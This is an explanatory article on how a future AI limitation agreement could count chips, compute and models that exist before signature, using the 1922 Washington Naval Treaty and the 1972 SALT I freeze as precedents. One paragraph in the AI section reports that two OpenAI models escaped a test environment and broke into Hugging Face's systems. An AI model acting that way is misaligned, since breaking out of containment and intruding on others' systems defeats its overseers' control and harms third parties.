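# How AI agreements could treat capabilities, compute and models built before signature

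## What is a baseline in an arms agreement?

A baseline in an arms agreement is the quantity, as of a stated date, from which the parties measure their limits or cuts. Governments that agree to limit warships or missiles almost always own some already and have others half built, and one side usually owns more than the other. They have to agree on what counts as already having a weapon before they can decide how many each side may have in future. Negotiators have faced this problem with battleships, nuclear missiles, chemical weapons and the gases that damage the ozone layer.

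Artificial intelligence raises the baseline question again. In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies called for slower development, and the United States and China opened official talks on AI risk. Neither government has yet agreed to limit chips or models. If governments ever do, they will have to decide what happens to the chips, data centres and models that companies built before anyone signed, and whether a party that built quickly during negotiations may keep its gains.

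### The basic terms

Suppose two families, the Moores and the Hales, share a small lake and want fewer motorboats on it. On 1 June they sign an agreement. The Moores have six boats and the Hales have two, and they agree to count the boats each family had at its dock on 1 May. That count is the baseline. 1 May is the cut-off date, and boats added after it don't increase a family's baseline. The boats at the dock are the stock, and the boats a family buys in a year are the flow.

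In April the Hales also paid a deposit on a third boat, which the yard will deliver in July. That boat is part of the pipeline, which is everything on order or under construction but unfinished at the cut-off date. Somebody has to decide whether it counts. The Hales will argue that they spent the money in good faith, and the Moores will argue that a boat that hasn't been delivered isn't making any noise. If the families then ban petrol engines on new boats but let the old ones run until they wear out, they are grandfathering, which means letting existing holdings continue under easier rules than new ones.

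Most of the trouble comes from the cut-off date. Say the Moores had only three boats at New Year, when the neighbours first complained, and bought three more in the spring. They bring six boats into the agreement if the cut-off is 1 May, but only three if it is 1 January. They may have bought the extra boats to improve their position or simply because they wanted them, and nobody can tell which by looking at the dock. That is a reason to pick a date before anybody had a motive to stock up. But an early date penalises innocent purchases as much as cynical ones, and it works only if someone knows how many boats were at the dock in January, when nobody was counting. The problem with a cut-off after signature is that both families then know exactly how long they have to buy more boats.

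Parties can do six things with existing holdings. The last column of the table gives the number of boats each rule would allow the Moores and the Hales.

| Rule | What the parties agree | Moores and Hales |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Each party stays at its current level. | 6 and 2 |
| Ratio rule | The parties keep their holdings in a set proportion, here 3 to 2. | 6 and 4 |
| Equal ceiling | Every party gets the same maximum, here four, whatever it held before. | 4 and 4 |
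| Destruction | The parties scrap what they have. | 0 and 0 |
| Limit on new production | The parties keep everything and restrict only what they add, here one boat a year each. | 7 and 3 after one year |
| Credit from an earlier date | The parties count only what existed on an earlier date, here New Year. | 3 and 2 |

The Moores will tend to prefer the freeze and the Hales the equal ceiling. The effect of the limit on new production, which looks like the mildest of the six rules, depends a lot on how the parties write it. If each family may add one boat a year, then after ten years they have sixteen and twelve. The Moores are still four boats ahead, but they have only a third more boats than the Hales, down from three times as many at the start. If each family may instead enlarge its fleet by ten per cent a year, the Moores end up with between fifteen and sixteen boats and the Hales with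 about five. The Moores still have three times as many boats, and the gap has grown from four to about ten. Under a percentage rule, the baseline matters for as long as the agreement lasts, so the parties have good reason to contest it. Parties can also combine rules, such as by freezing first and moving to an equal ceiling later.

### What there is to count in AI

Boats are easy to count, but an AI agreement would have to deal with chips, data centres, trained models and know-how.

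Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, many designed by the American company Nvidia, that companies install by the thousand in data centres. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) and the size of a training run in total FLOP. During training, a program works through an enormous amount of text or other data and adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file. Running a model means giving it a question or a task and computing the output from the weights, which don't change. Developers can also train a finished model further, which they call post-training.

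A limit on chips and a limit on training runs do different jobs, because one restricts a rate and the other a total. Nvidia's H100, a chip so common that analysts convert mixed fleets into "H100-equivalents", does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training. Ten thousand of them, working at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

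At the same efficiency, a hundred thousand of these chips would finish that run in ten days. If an agreement capped only the size of a run, the owner of the larger stock could do ten such runs in the time the other took to do one. If it capped only the number of chips, a developer could still reach any total amount of computation by training for longer. Largely the same chips are used to train models and to run them, so a company can switch a data centre from answering customers' questions to training a successor model.

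The rest is know-how, meaning the methods, code and staff experience that let one company build a better model than another with the same chips. Inspectors cannot put it under seal. Some of it is now in the models themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

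Warships belonged to navies, but AI chips and models belong mostly to companies, and the company that uses a chip often doesn't own it. Anthropic rents much of its data-centre capacity from others and is a major customer of Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI business (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). The owner and user may also be in different countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If a chip is in one country, belongs to a company from another and is used by a customer in China, negotiators would have to decide whose baseline includes it.

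Governments can intervene in AI companies' operations. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Those interventions concerned who could use the models and did not settle what a government should do with the weights.

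Some models are also invisible from outside the company. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI told Nolan that it had since deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It is debatable whether a model in that state counts as part of a company's stock, since it is out of use for now but presumably not hard to bring back.

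The speed of AI development also makes the baseline date important. In April Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. By late July OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, and in August it was slowing work on a newer model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. Models would advance by a generation during a year-long negotiation, so a baseline set on the first day of talks would describe very different holdings from one set on the last. A party that expects the later date has a reason to keep building during the talks. This would be unilateral scaling, which means expanding compute or capabilities on one's own decision before an agreement binds anyone.

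### Where talks stood in early December 2026

The AI industry uses "pacing" to mean deliberately developing frontier AI, the most capable models, below maximum speed. The word spread after 28 July 2026, when employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

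They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party, rather than a pause. The signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no laboratory would slow down first. Axios likened the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

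Six weeks later the heads of the companies went further. On 12 September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, but that progress "will still seem fast". Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Musk, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, agreed in their own posts. According to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest laboratories took nine hours to take the same position. Some critics saw the calls for a slowdown as a bid for market position.

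Slower improvement is a limit on flow, because companies would add capability at a lower rate but keep the models and chips they already had. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists five: risk assessment, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-like access, a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing their own successors), and pacing itself. The speed limit is also a limit on flow.

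Nobody has settled what the speedometer would measure. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), by Leicht and Singer, Anton Leicht names three candidates: the capabilities of models, the allocation of computing power, and the way a company divides its resources between serving current models and developing new ones. A baseline would require test results for capabilities, an inventory of chips for computing power, and a look at the company's internal accounts for the division of resources. Leicht found that the rest of the industry had hardly engaged with the substance of Amodei's ideas.

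Governments have moved less than the companies. China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls as "fearmongering". Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, thinks Beijing may change its position if Chinese companies begin to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. President Trump publicly rejected guardrails in the same weeks that US officials held a first AI dialogue with China (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

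On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. US trade representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

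Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments did announce a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Their official texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), match closely, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The next exchange was due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two sides had talked at a technical level and had nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

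Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if the agreement works, it governs how armed forces use AI and does not limit the amount of compute.

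The new chip restrictions, which came three days before that meeting, may matter more for a future baseline. A country that cannot buy chips will have fewer of them when negotiations begin, so a party can improve its relative position by limiting what the other side can buy as well as by building more itself. Bessent, who speaks for one of the competitors, told CNBC that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced China could buy under licence. He also said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while China tried to build its own chips, an effort he judged "probably many years behind".

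Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Rubio expects leaders to discuss AI. So far the two governments have not agreed on a limit on chips, a maximum size for training runs or a cut-off date. If they later chose a freeze at signature, every chip that a company installs in the meantime and still has on that day would count in full toward the baseline, but the same chip would add nothing if they credited only what existed before December 2026.

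## How did the 1922 naval treaty count existing ships?

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set the size of five countries' battle fleets largely in proportion to the ships each already had, including those still under construction. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed it on 6 February 1922, after a conference that opened in Washington on 12 November 1921. It mainly limited capital ships, the big-gun battleships and battle cruisers by which navies then measured their strength.

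Three of the five countries were in a building race in 1921. The United States was partway through its 1916 programme of sixteen capital ships. Japan still had fifteen to complete that January, according to press reports that an Admiralty minister relayed to the British Parliament (Hansard, 1921). Britain had just ordered four very large capital ships. None of the three could easily afford the race. Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, had admitted in 1919 that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States, as the historian Sadao Asada recounts in a chapter of *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, edited by Goldstein and Maurer (1994).

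### Hughes's method

Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, opened the conference with a plan that named individual ships. The plan, published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), called for the three largest navies to stop building capital ships for at least ten years and to scrap many of those they had. The remaining ships would be in a ratio of roughly 10:10:6 for the United States, Britain and Japan.

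American experts derived the ratio from what Hughes called existing naval strength. They added up the tonnage of each navy's finished capital ships, plus a share of the tonnage of each unfinished ship based on how much of it had been built. According to *The Naval Ratio*, a November 1921 news report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, a ship 50 per cent complete counted as half a ship of her size. A 32,000-ton battleship at that stage would add 16,000 tons.

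Hughes then applied the ratio by listing which ships each navy would keep and which it would scrap.

| Tons | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships to keep | 500,650 (18 ships) | 604,450 (22) | 299,700 (10) |
| Older ships to scrap | 227,740 (15) | 411,375 (19) | 159,828 (10) |
| New ships to scrap, at their finished size | 618,000 (15) | 172,000 (4) | 289,100 (7) |

Hughes had to decide when a planned ship counted as a ship. In the tonnage Japan would give up, he included two of its seven new ships, the *Atago* and the *Takao*, which shipyards had not yet laid down but had assembled some material for. He left out eight others that Japan would also abandon, because they existed only on paper.

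### The disputed count

In a telegram published by the State Department as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes said that existing strength put the US–Japan ratio "nearer 10–5 than 10–6", and that he had offered six to be generous. The Japanese delegation at first put the strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147 : 100 : 70.5, according to *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The US and Japanese governments differed by more than a quarter on the relative size of the Japanese navy, even though battleships are hard to hide.

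Naval officers from the three countries went through the calculations together. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921) records that on 5 December Hughes told the French ambassador, Jules Jusserand, that they had found no important difference in the figures themselves. The disagreement was about whether to include ships under construction.

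Japan's strength relative to the United States depended on which ships counted as existing. In Hughes's proposal, the ships each navy would keep, plus the older ones it would scrap, total 728,390 tons for the United States, 1,015,825 for Britain and 459,528 for Japan. (The British figure is a little high, because Britain had already scrapped some of the ships listed.) By this count, Japan had 63 per cent of American strength. Adding the *Mutsu*, a new 33,800-ton battleship that Japan considered finished and Hughes did not, raises the figure to 68 per cent, close to the ratio Japan claimed.

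Now add the unfinished ships. Hughes said only that some of the American ones were between 60 and more than 80 per cent complete, so the following percentages are guesses. Suppose that the fifteen American ships were half complete on average, that the *Mutsu* counted in full, that Japan's six other new ships averaged a quarter, and that Britain had barely started its four. Then

United States: 728,390 + 0.5 × 618,000 ≈ 1,037,000 tons

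Japan: 459,528 + 33,800 + 0.25 × 255,300 ≈ 557,000 tons

Counting the half-built American ships lowers Britain from 139 per cent of American strength to 98 per cent, or roughly equal, and lowers Japan by about a fifth, to 54 per cent. Both figures are very close to what Hughes maintained.

Both counts are defensible. An unfinished battleship can't fight, but a navy that will have it in a year or two is stronger than one that won't. The United States had also spent more than $330 million on the fifteen ships, and Hughes told Jusserand that his government could not ignore work already done. Oddly, he was offering to scrap all fifteen, so ships that would never go to sea would raise the American share for as long as the treaty lasted.

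### Unfinished ships as something to trade

The American programme also gave Hughes leverage, because the others had to consider what would happen if he withdrew the offer. Britain had the largest fleet, but 1914-1918-online explains that the Royal Navy could expect to finish third in a continued race, so accepting equality with the United States was better. Japan could not keep up either. Its prime minister, Takahashi, later told parliament that because of the conference Japan could cut military spending and "have a little surplus for the future", according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

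Hughes may have been offering to scrap ships that the United States would have stopped paying for anyway. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that arms control usually ratifies decisions that governments have already made, and uses the Washington treaty as an example. American voters wanted lower military spending after the war, and in 1920 they had rejected Woodrow Wilson's agenda, which included a larger navy, as Somogyi and Blanton (2022) recount in *The Washington Naval Treaty*. But foreign governments could see ships that were more than half built, and could not be sure that Congress would cancel them.

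The naval history site Navy General Board reports a consensus among historians that Britain formalised the orders for its four ships a few weeks before the conference purely to have something to bargain with, and that the Treasury never intended to fund them. Under Hughes's percentage rule, such ships added next to nothing to a navy's strength, which is an advantage of giving credit by progress. But he entered them at their full 172,000 tons in the tally of what each country was giving up, so a government could look generous by giving up ships it had spent little on.

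### The *Mutsu*

Hughes listed the *Mutsu* as launched, meaning afloat but not yet ready for service, but Japanese newspapers insisted that the navy had already commissioned her. Hughes had let each of the three navies keep one recently completed ship: the *Maryland* for the United States, the *Hood* for Britain and the *Nagato* for Japan. The *Mutsu* was the *Nagato*'s sister ship, and Japan refused to give her up. By 30 November the talks had deadlocked.

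Hughes, Kato and Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, began settling the matter on 12 December at Hughes's house. They spent little time on whether the *Mutsu* was finished and argued instead about what the other two navies should get if Japan kept her. They compared the navies by their ships designed after the Battle of Jutland in 1916, because those ships incorporated its lessons. With the *Mutsu*, Japan would have two post-Jutland ships, so Hughes wanted to finish two American ones. Balfour objected that Britain had nothing comparable, since its designers had drawn up the *Hood* before the battle and only partly revised her. He asked to build two of the four giant ships that Britain had just ordered. Hughes refused, and the next day they compromised on two smaller British ships of no more than 35,000 tons each.

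Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up the older *Settsu*. The United States could finish the *Colorado* and the *West Virginia* and would then scrap two older ships. This raised its total from 500,650 tons to 525,850. Britain would scrap four older ships once its two new ones were ready. The dispute over the *Mutsu* had thus added five new battleships to the plan. Sir John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, was delighted. According to Papers Past's *Smaller Navies*, he thought Japan was justified in objecting and pointed out that Britain would otherwise have had no right to its two new ships.

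The measurements of ships' progress were also loose. The official statement of 15 December described the *Colorado* and the *Washington* as about 90 per cent complete. The Americans later chose to finish the *West Virginia* instead of her sister, the *Washington*, because they had spent more on the *West Virginia*. Yet Papers Past had reported in November that the *West Virginia* had cost $15 million and needed another $10 million, which would make her 60 per cent complete. Either at least one of these figures is wrong or the two reports measured progress differently.

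Navies also measured tonnage differently. The same official statement equated 35,000 British tons with 37,000 American tons. Hughes's list put the 22 British ships at 604,450 tons, but the treaty text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives 580,450 for a list that differs by only one ship. To deal with this, the parties let each navy keep its own ratings for finished ships and defined a standard displacement for new ones.

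### Existing strength or national needs

Kato also had an argument for a larger share that did not depend on counting. He said in a public statement that Japan's geographical position entitled it to slightly more than 60 per cent. Hughes replied, through the ambassador in Tokyo, that the only alternatives were to compete or to stop "where we are". He said that raising Japan's share on "general assumptions of national needs" would mean going back to competitive building.

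He reasoned that any country can find grounds for a larger navy. Britain had an empire to supply by sea, the United States had two oceans to defend, and no judge could weigh these needs against Japan's. If one government won extra ships by describing its needs, the others would describe theirs, and they would compete over claims of need as they had competed over ships. The ships each country had already built or was building were at least matters of fact.

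But the ratio also reflected what each navy thought it needed. Japanese planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack them would have to be at least one and a half times as strong as theirs. At 10 to 7 the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong, just below that threshold, and at 10 to 6 it would be 1.67 times as strong, which is above it. American naval planners had concluded much the same, and 1914-1918-online gives this as the reason the American delegation wanted a 40 per cent margin. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the Japanese delegation's chief naval expert and no ally of his minister, thought so too. Hughes said he had not selected a ratio for Japan, but he proposed six, the number his own navy needed, when his experts' count gave something nearer five and the Japanese count gave seven.

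Kato Tomosaburo overruled his expert and accepted the ratio. According to Asada's account in Goldstein and Maurer, he decided almost at once that avoiding war with the United States mattered more. In return, he obtained an agreement that the United States, Britain and Japan would keep their fortifications and naval bases in much of the western Pacific as they stood on the day of signing. This freeze covered American islands including the Philippines and Guam, where an attacking fleet would have needed bases. Japan's geographical position thus affected the terms of the settlement, though not the tonnage Japan was allowed.

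### The French objection

Hughes had left France and Italy out of his November figures because of the "extraordinary conditions" the war had created for their navies. The French worried that the United States, Britain and Japan would agree on a principle in the meantime and then apply it to France. Jusserand and René Viviani, one of the French delegates, pointed out that the war had put France in a different position from those three countries, which could still build. Counting only the ships that existed in 1921 would leave out the battleships France had wanted but could not build during the war.

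Hughes answered in a message to Aristide Briand, the French prime minister. According to a report in Papers Past, he wrote that in dealing with Britain and Japan he had taken the facts as they were, "without academic discussion of national needs and aspirations". The three large navies were cutting their strength by about 40 per cent. The same cut would leave France with 102,000 tons, and he was offering 175,000. These figures imply that France already had about 170,000 tons, so Hughes was exempting it from the cut but giving it no credit for ships it might have built. He added that without an agreement Britain and the United States would soon have million-ton navies, about six times the size of France's.

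On 16 December the French delegates claimed the right to build ten battleships of 35,000 tons during the ten-year holiday, to match Japan. The Spectator (1921) was unsure whether they were serious. The ten ships would have totalled 350,000 tons, more than Japan's eventual ceiling of 315,000. Briand gave way within days, but only on capital ships. The Evening Post (1921) reported that France would not accept the same proportion for cruisers, torpedo craft and submarines.

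According to Papers Past, Italy wanted a navy as large as France's and a limit as low as possible. This was shrewd because Italy had the smaller fleet by tonnage. The treaty let France keep 221,170 metric tons for the time being and Italy 182,800, but it limited each country's replacement fleet to 175,000 tons. It also made some allowance for the war by letting both countries start new battleships in 1927. Japan and the United States had to wait until late 1931, except for two ships that the United States was finishing.

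### After the count

The ratio took full effect only as navies replaced their old ships. Each navy could replace a capital ship twenty years after its completion, up to a ceiling of 525,000 tons for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan. Britain began with 558,950 tons, counting its two new ships, and the United States with 525,850, but replacement would make the two equal. The parties also restricted improvements to the ships they kept. They could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines but, with a few exceptions, could not fit bigger main guns or thicker side armour.

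"In order to effect economy", the treaty let each country convert two hulls due to be scrapped into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Carriers had their own total tonnage limits, 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan, and hardly any navy had carriers to count toward them. The United States finished two battle cruisers as the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, both on Hughes's original list for scrapping. Somogyi and Blanton say these clauses contributed significantly to the rise of the aircraft carrier.

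Navies shifted their competition to ships that the treaty hardly limited. In November 1921 Hughes had proposed limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. He would have let navies finish any of these ships if they had laid its keel by 11 November, the day before his speech, so that nobody could start a ship in response to the speech. The final treaty did not include these limits. It restricted each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a navy could build as many cruisers as it liked.

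The American navy soon came to dislike its own government's method of basing ratios on existing strength. In December 1922 its officials opposed a conference on cruisers, submarines and aircraft because other countries would probably ask for the same method, and the United States was far behind in several of these types, the New Zealand Herald's *Naval Armaments* (1922) reported. Japan's naval staff also saw that existing strength would matter. It wanted to speed up construction to be in a strong position at the next conference, Asada writes in Goldstein and Maurer. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed over cruisers, and the powers did not agree on limits for the smaller ships until 1930, in London.

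By then Japanese support for the ratio was weakening. Kato Tomosaburo had died in 1923, and Kato Kanji had built a strong following in the naval staff. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, Kato Kanji had wept and declared that war with America started then. He had argued from the start that a sovereign country was entitled to equality, and that 70 per cent was already a concession. In early 1934 Foreign Minister Hirota told parliament he doubted that limiting navies by ratio was rational, according to the US ambassador's telegram, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*. Japan gave notice that year that it would not renew the naval treaties.

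At a last conference in London, Japan demanded a "common upper limit" for all navies in place of the ratio, and walked out in January 1936 when the others refused. In a document reproduced by ibiblio, the American government argued that equal navies would make Japan superior because of "the difference in relative needs and vulnerability". This argument relied on national needs, which Hughes had refused to discuss at all fifteen years earlier.

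## How did missile treaties treat existing forces?

The first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles, in 1972, froze the United States and the Soviet Union at the numbers each had built or begun to build. The Soviet numbers were much higher. Within months the US Congress asked for equal limits in the next agreement, and every later treaty on these forces set the same limits for both sides.

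### The freeze of 1972

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). On the same day they signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Soviet leaders wanted that treaty enough to accept limits on their own missiles. The five-year Interim Agreement covered intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), most of which stood in underground silos, and ballistic missiles on submarines. The parties counted launchers (silos and submarine tubes) because satellites could photograph a silo but not what was in it.

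Article I of the *Interim Agreement* (1972), as printed by the Federation of American Scientists, barred both sides from starting to build fixed land-based launchers after 1 July, five weeks after signature. On its own, this would have left them time to start more silos. But an agreed statement gave them the right to finish launchers under active construction on the day of signature, and that right did not cover silos begun in June.

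The text gives no totals for land-based launchers. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* puts them at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet. The CIA's October 1972 estimate, *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*, counted 1,527 Soviet launchers in service and mentioned 85 new silos, so launchers not yet in service probably explain most of the difference.

For submarines, Article III took as the baseline the launchers "operational and under construction" on the date of signature. A protocol set the figures.

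| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, baseline | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |

To go from the baseline to the ceiling, a party had to retire one old launcher for each new one. The old launcher could be a land-based type from before 1964 or a tube on an older submarine. The United States had 54 old land-based launchers to trade in, which took it from 656 to 710. The Soviet Union had about 209. The trades did not change each side's combined total of land- and sea-based launchers, which was 1,710 for the United States and about 2,358, or 38 per cent more, for the Soviet Union.

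### Forty-eight submarines or forty-one

Soviet negotiators at first wanted to leave submarines out of the agreement. When they gave way, the two sides had to agree on how many the Soviet Union was building, and the Americans didn't really know. Soviet yards assembled submarines inside large halls, so the CIA studied photographs of the parts going in.

In the spring of 1972, American analysts discovered that they had overestimated how fast the Soviet Union was building submarines. They had noticed new submarines leaving the yards in an odd order and took this as a sign of faster construction, but the Soviet Union had slowed down to modify the design, as two White House staff members explained to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser (Odeen and Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From Philip Odeen and Helmut Sonnenfeldt*). The Americans had thought that a freeze at the end of May would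 leave the Soviet Union with 43 to 45 modern submarines carrying 690 to 720 launchers. The new estimate was 41 submarines and about 604 launchers. The American offer was therefore less generous than intended, and the Americans had already passed the inflated figures to the Soviet side through press leaks and remarks by Gerard Smith, their chief negotiator.

Kissinger had also been willing to trade the cut-off date. In March he told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would probably move it, which "would add a number of submarines to the total" (*Memorandum of Conversation*, State Department Office of the Historian).

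On 17 May Moscow instructed its delegation to claim 48 modern submarines "operational and under construction". Four days later, in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger (1972) told Smith to refuse and wrote that the figure should be 41 to 43, which "corresponds to real situation".

By then the two sides had largely agreed on the ceiling of 950 launchers and 62 submarines. The baseline still mattered because it determined how many old launchers the Soviet Union would have to scrap as it built up to that ceiling. It could complete any submarine in the baseline without scrapping any, but would have to scrap sixteen for each sixteen-tube submarine above the baseline.

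On 25 May, Kissinger argued in the Kremlin with Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, and Leonid Smirnov, a deputy premier, over the baseline for submarine missile launchers. Smirnov multiplied 48 submarines by 16 tubes and proposed 768. "The arithmetic is not hard, the politics is hard," Kissinger replied, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*. He preferred 740, including about 100 launchers on two older classes of submarine, which the Americans called the H-class (nuclear-powered) and G-class (diesel-powered). Gromyko called the old boats "toys" and refused to count them.

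Smirnov accepted that the figure of 740 covered every nuclear-powered submarine, including the H-class. The two sides still had to decide how to treat diesel submarines. Kissinger suggested leaving them out unless the Soviet Union put modern missiles on them, and the final protocol includes that rule.

| Baseline | Launchers | Submarines included | Old launchers to scrap before reaching 950 modern ones |
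|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 768 | Modern only | 182 |
| American proposal | 740 | Modern, H-class and G-class | 310 |
| Agreed | 740 | Modern and H-class | 240 |

The American version would have required the Soviet Union to give up practically every old launcher it had. The compromise was more generous to the Soviet Union than its position near the middle suggests, because of how the 740 was chosen. In *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, Smith (1972) explained that he had started from a CIA estimate of 608 to 652 modern launchers, finished or under construction, and added the 100 old ones, which made 708 to 752. He called 740, toward the top of that range, "a relatively safe arbitrary figure". It also suited the ceiling, since 740 plus the 209 old land-based launchers comes to 949.

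The negotiators kept the figure of 740 launchers when they took the diesel boats out of the count. Without the roughly 70 launchers on those boats, Smith's range would have been 638 to 682 launchers. The Soviet Union could thus add between 58 and 102 launchers, or about four to six submarines, before it had to scrap anything.

Smith wrote in his memoirs that he worried the formula would be an admission of "a free ride for the Soviets". Kissinger replied sharply, in a message quoted in the notes to Smith's *Backchannel Message From the Head of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, that the diesel boats had to surface to fire and carried less than 3 per cent of the Soviet force. "What are we giving up that we were going to do?" he asked. Kissinger had a point, because without an agreement the Soviet Union could have kept all its old launchers and built as many new ones as it liked. But he was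 defending the bargain as a whole, and Smith was right that the baseline no longer matched the count. According to Kissinger's memoirs, the Soviet Union kept the thirty H-class missiles and stopped at 920 modern ones.

The Soviet Union probably did not have 48 modern submarines built or under construction at signature. In October the CIA counted 44, and the yards may have started some of those after May. Brezhnev defended the number as compensation for geography rather than as a count. Another record of the summit, also titled *Memorandum of Conversation* and by the Office of the Historian, quotes him telling Nixon that the 48 submarines were there "to compensate for our territorial disadvantage". American submarines could use bases near Soviet waters, while Soviet submarines had no similar bases near the United States. Moscow also wanted compensation for the British and French submarines,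 and declared that it would build more if America's allies did. The United States rejected that declaration twice.

In 1921, Hughes had refused to discuss this kind of argument, based on national needs. Kissinger told Gromyko privately that the higher ceiling was "a compensation for geographic inequality", but he would not let the Soviet Union include the same compensation again in the count of its existing forces.

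### What the freeze left out

The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States was ahead in both. It had about 450 B-52s against about 190 Soviet heavy bombers, according to the *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Kissinger's office. It was also fitting its missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile hit several targets. MIRVs would roughly double the number of warheads on Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBMs, from about 1,100 to 2,100 without any new silos. A limit on the number of AI chips would have a similar gap if the parties could replace old chips with faster ones.

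The freeze also required little of the United States, which had no plans for more land-based missiles and whose next submarine was years away. The notes advised officials to compare the agreement with what would happen without one. According to the notes, the Soviet Union was producing eight or nine submarines a year and could have 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, while the agreement allowed 62. The CIA's October estimate was lower, at six or seven a year, which would give 71 to 78. Both totals are well above 62, but the difference between them shows how a government can make an agreement look better by assuming that the other side would have built quickly.

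Critics instead judged the freeze by its unequal limits. An analysis in the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) points out that the defenders' comparison ignored the levels at which the talks had begun. Kissinger's office also expected critics to object that the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs while the United States could not catch up in missile numbers. The objection proved correct for as long as the freeze lasted. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in the mid-1970s, on bigger missiles that could carry more of them.

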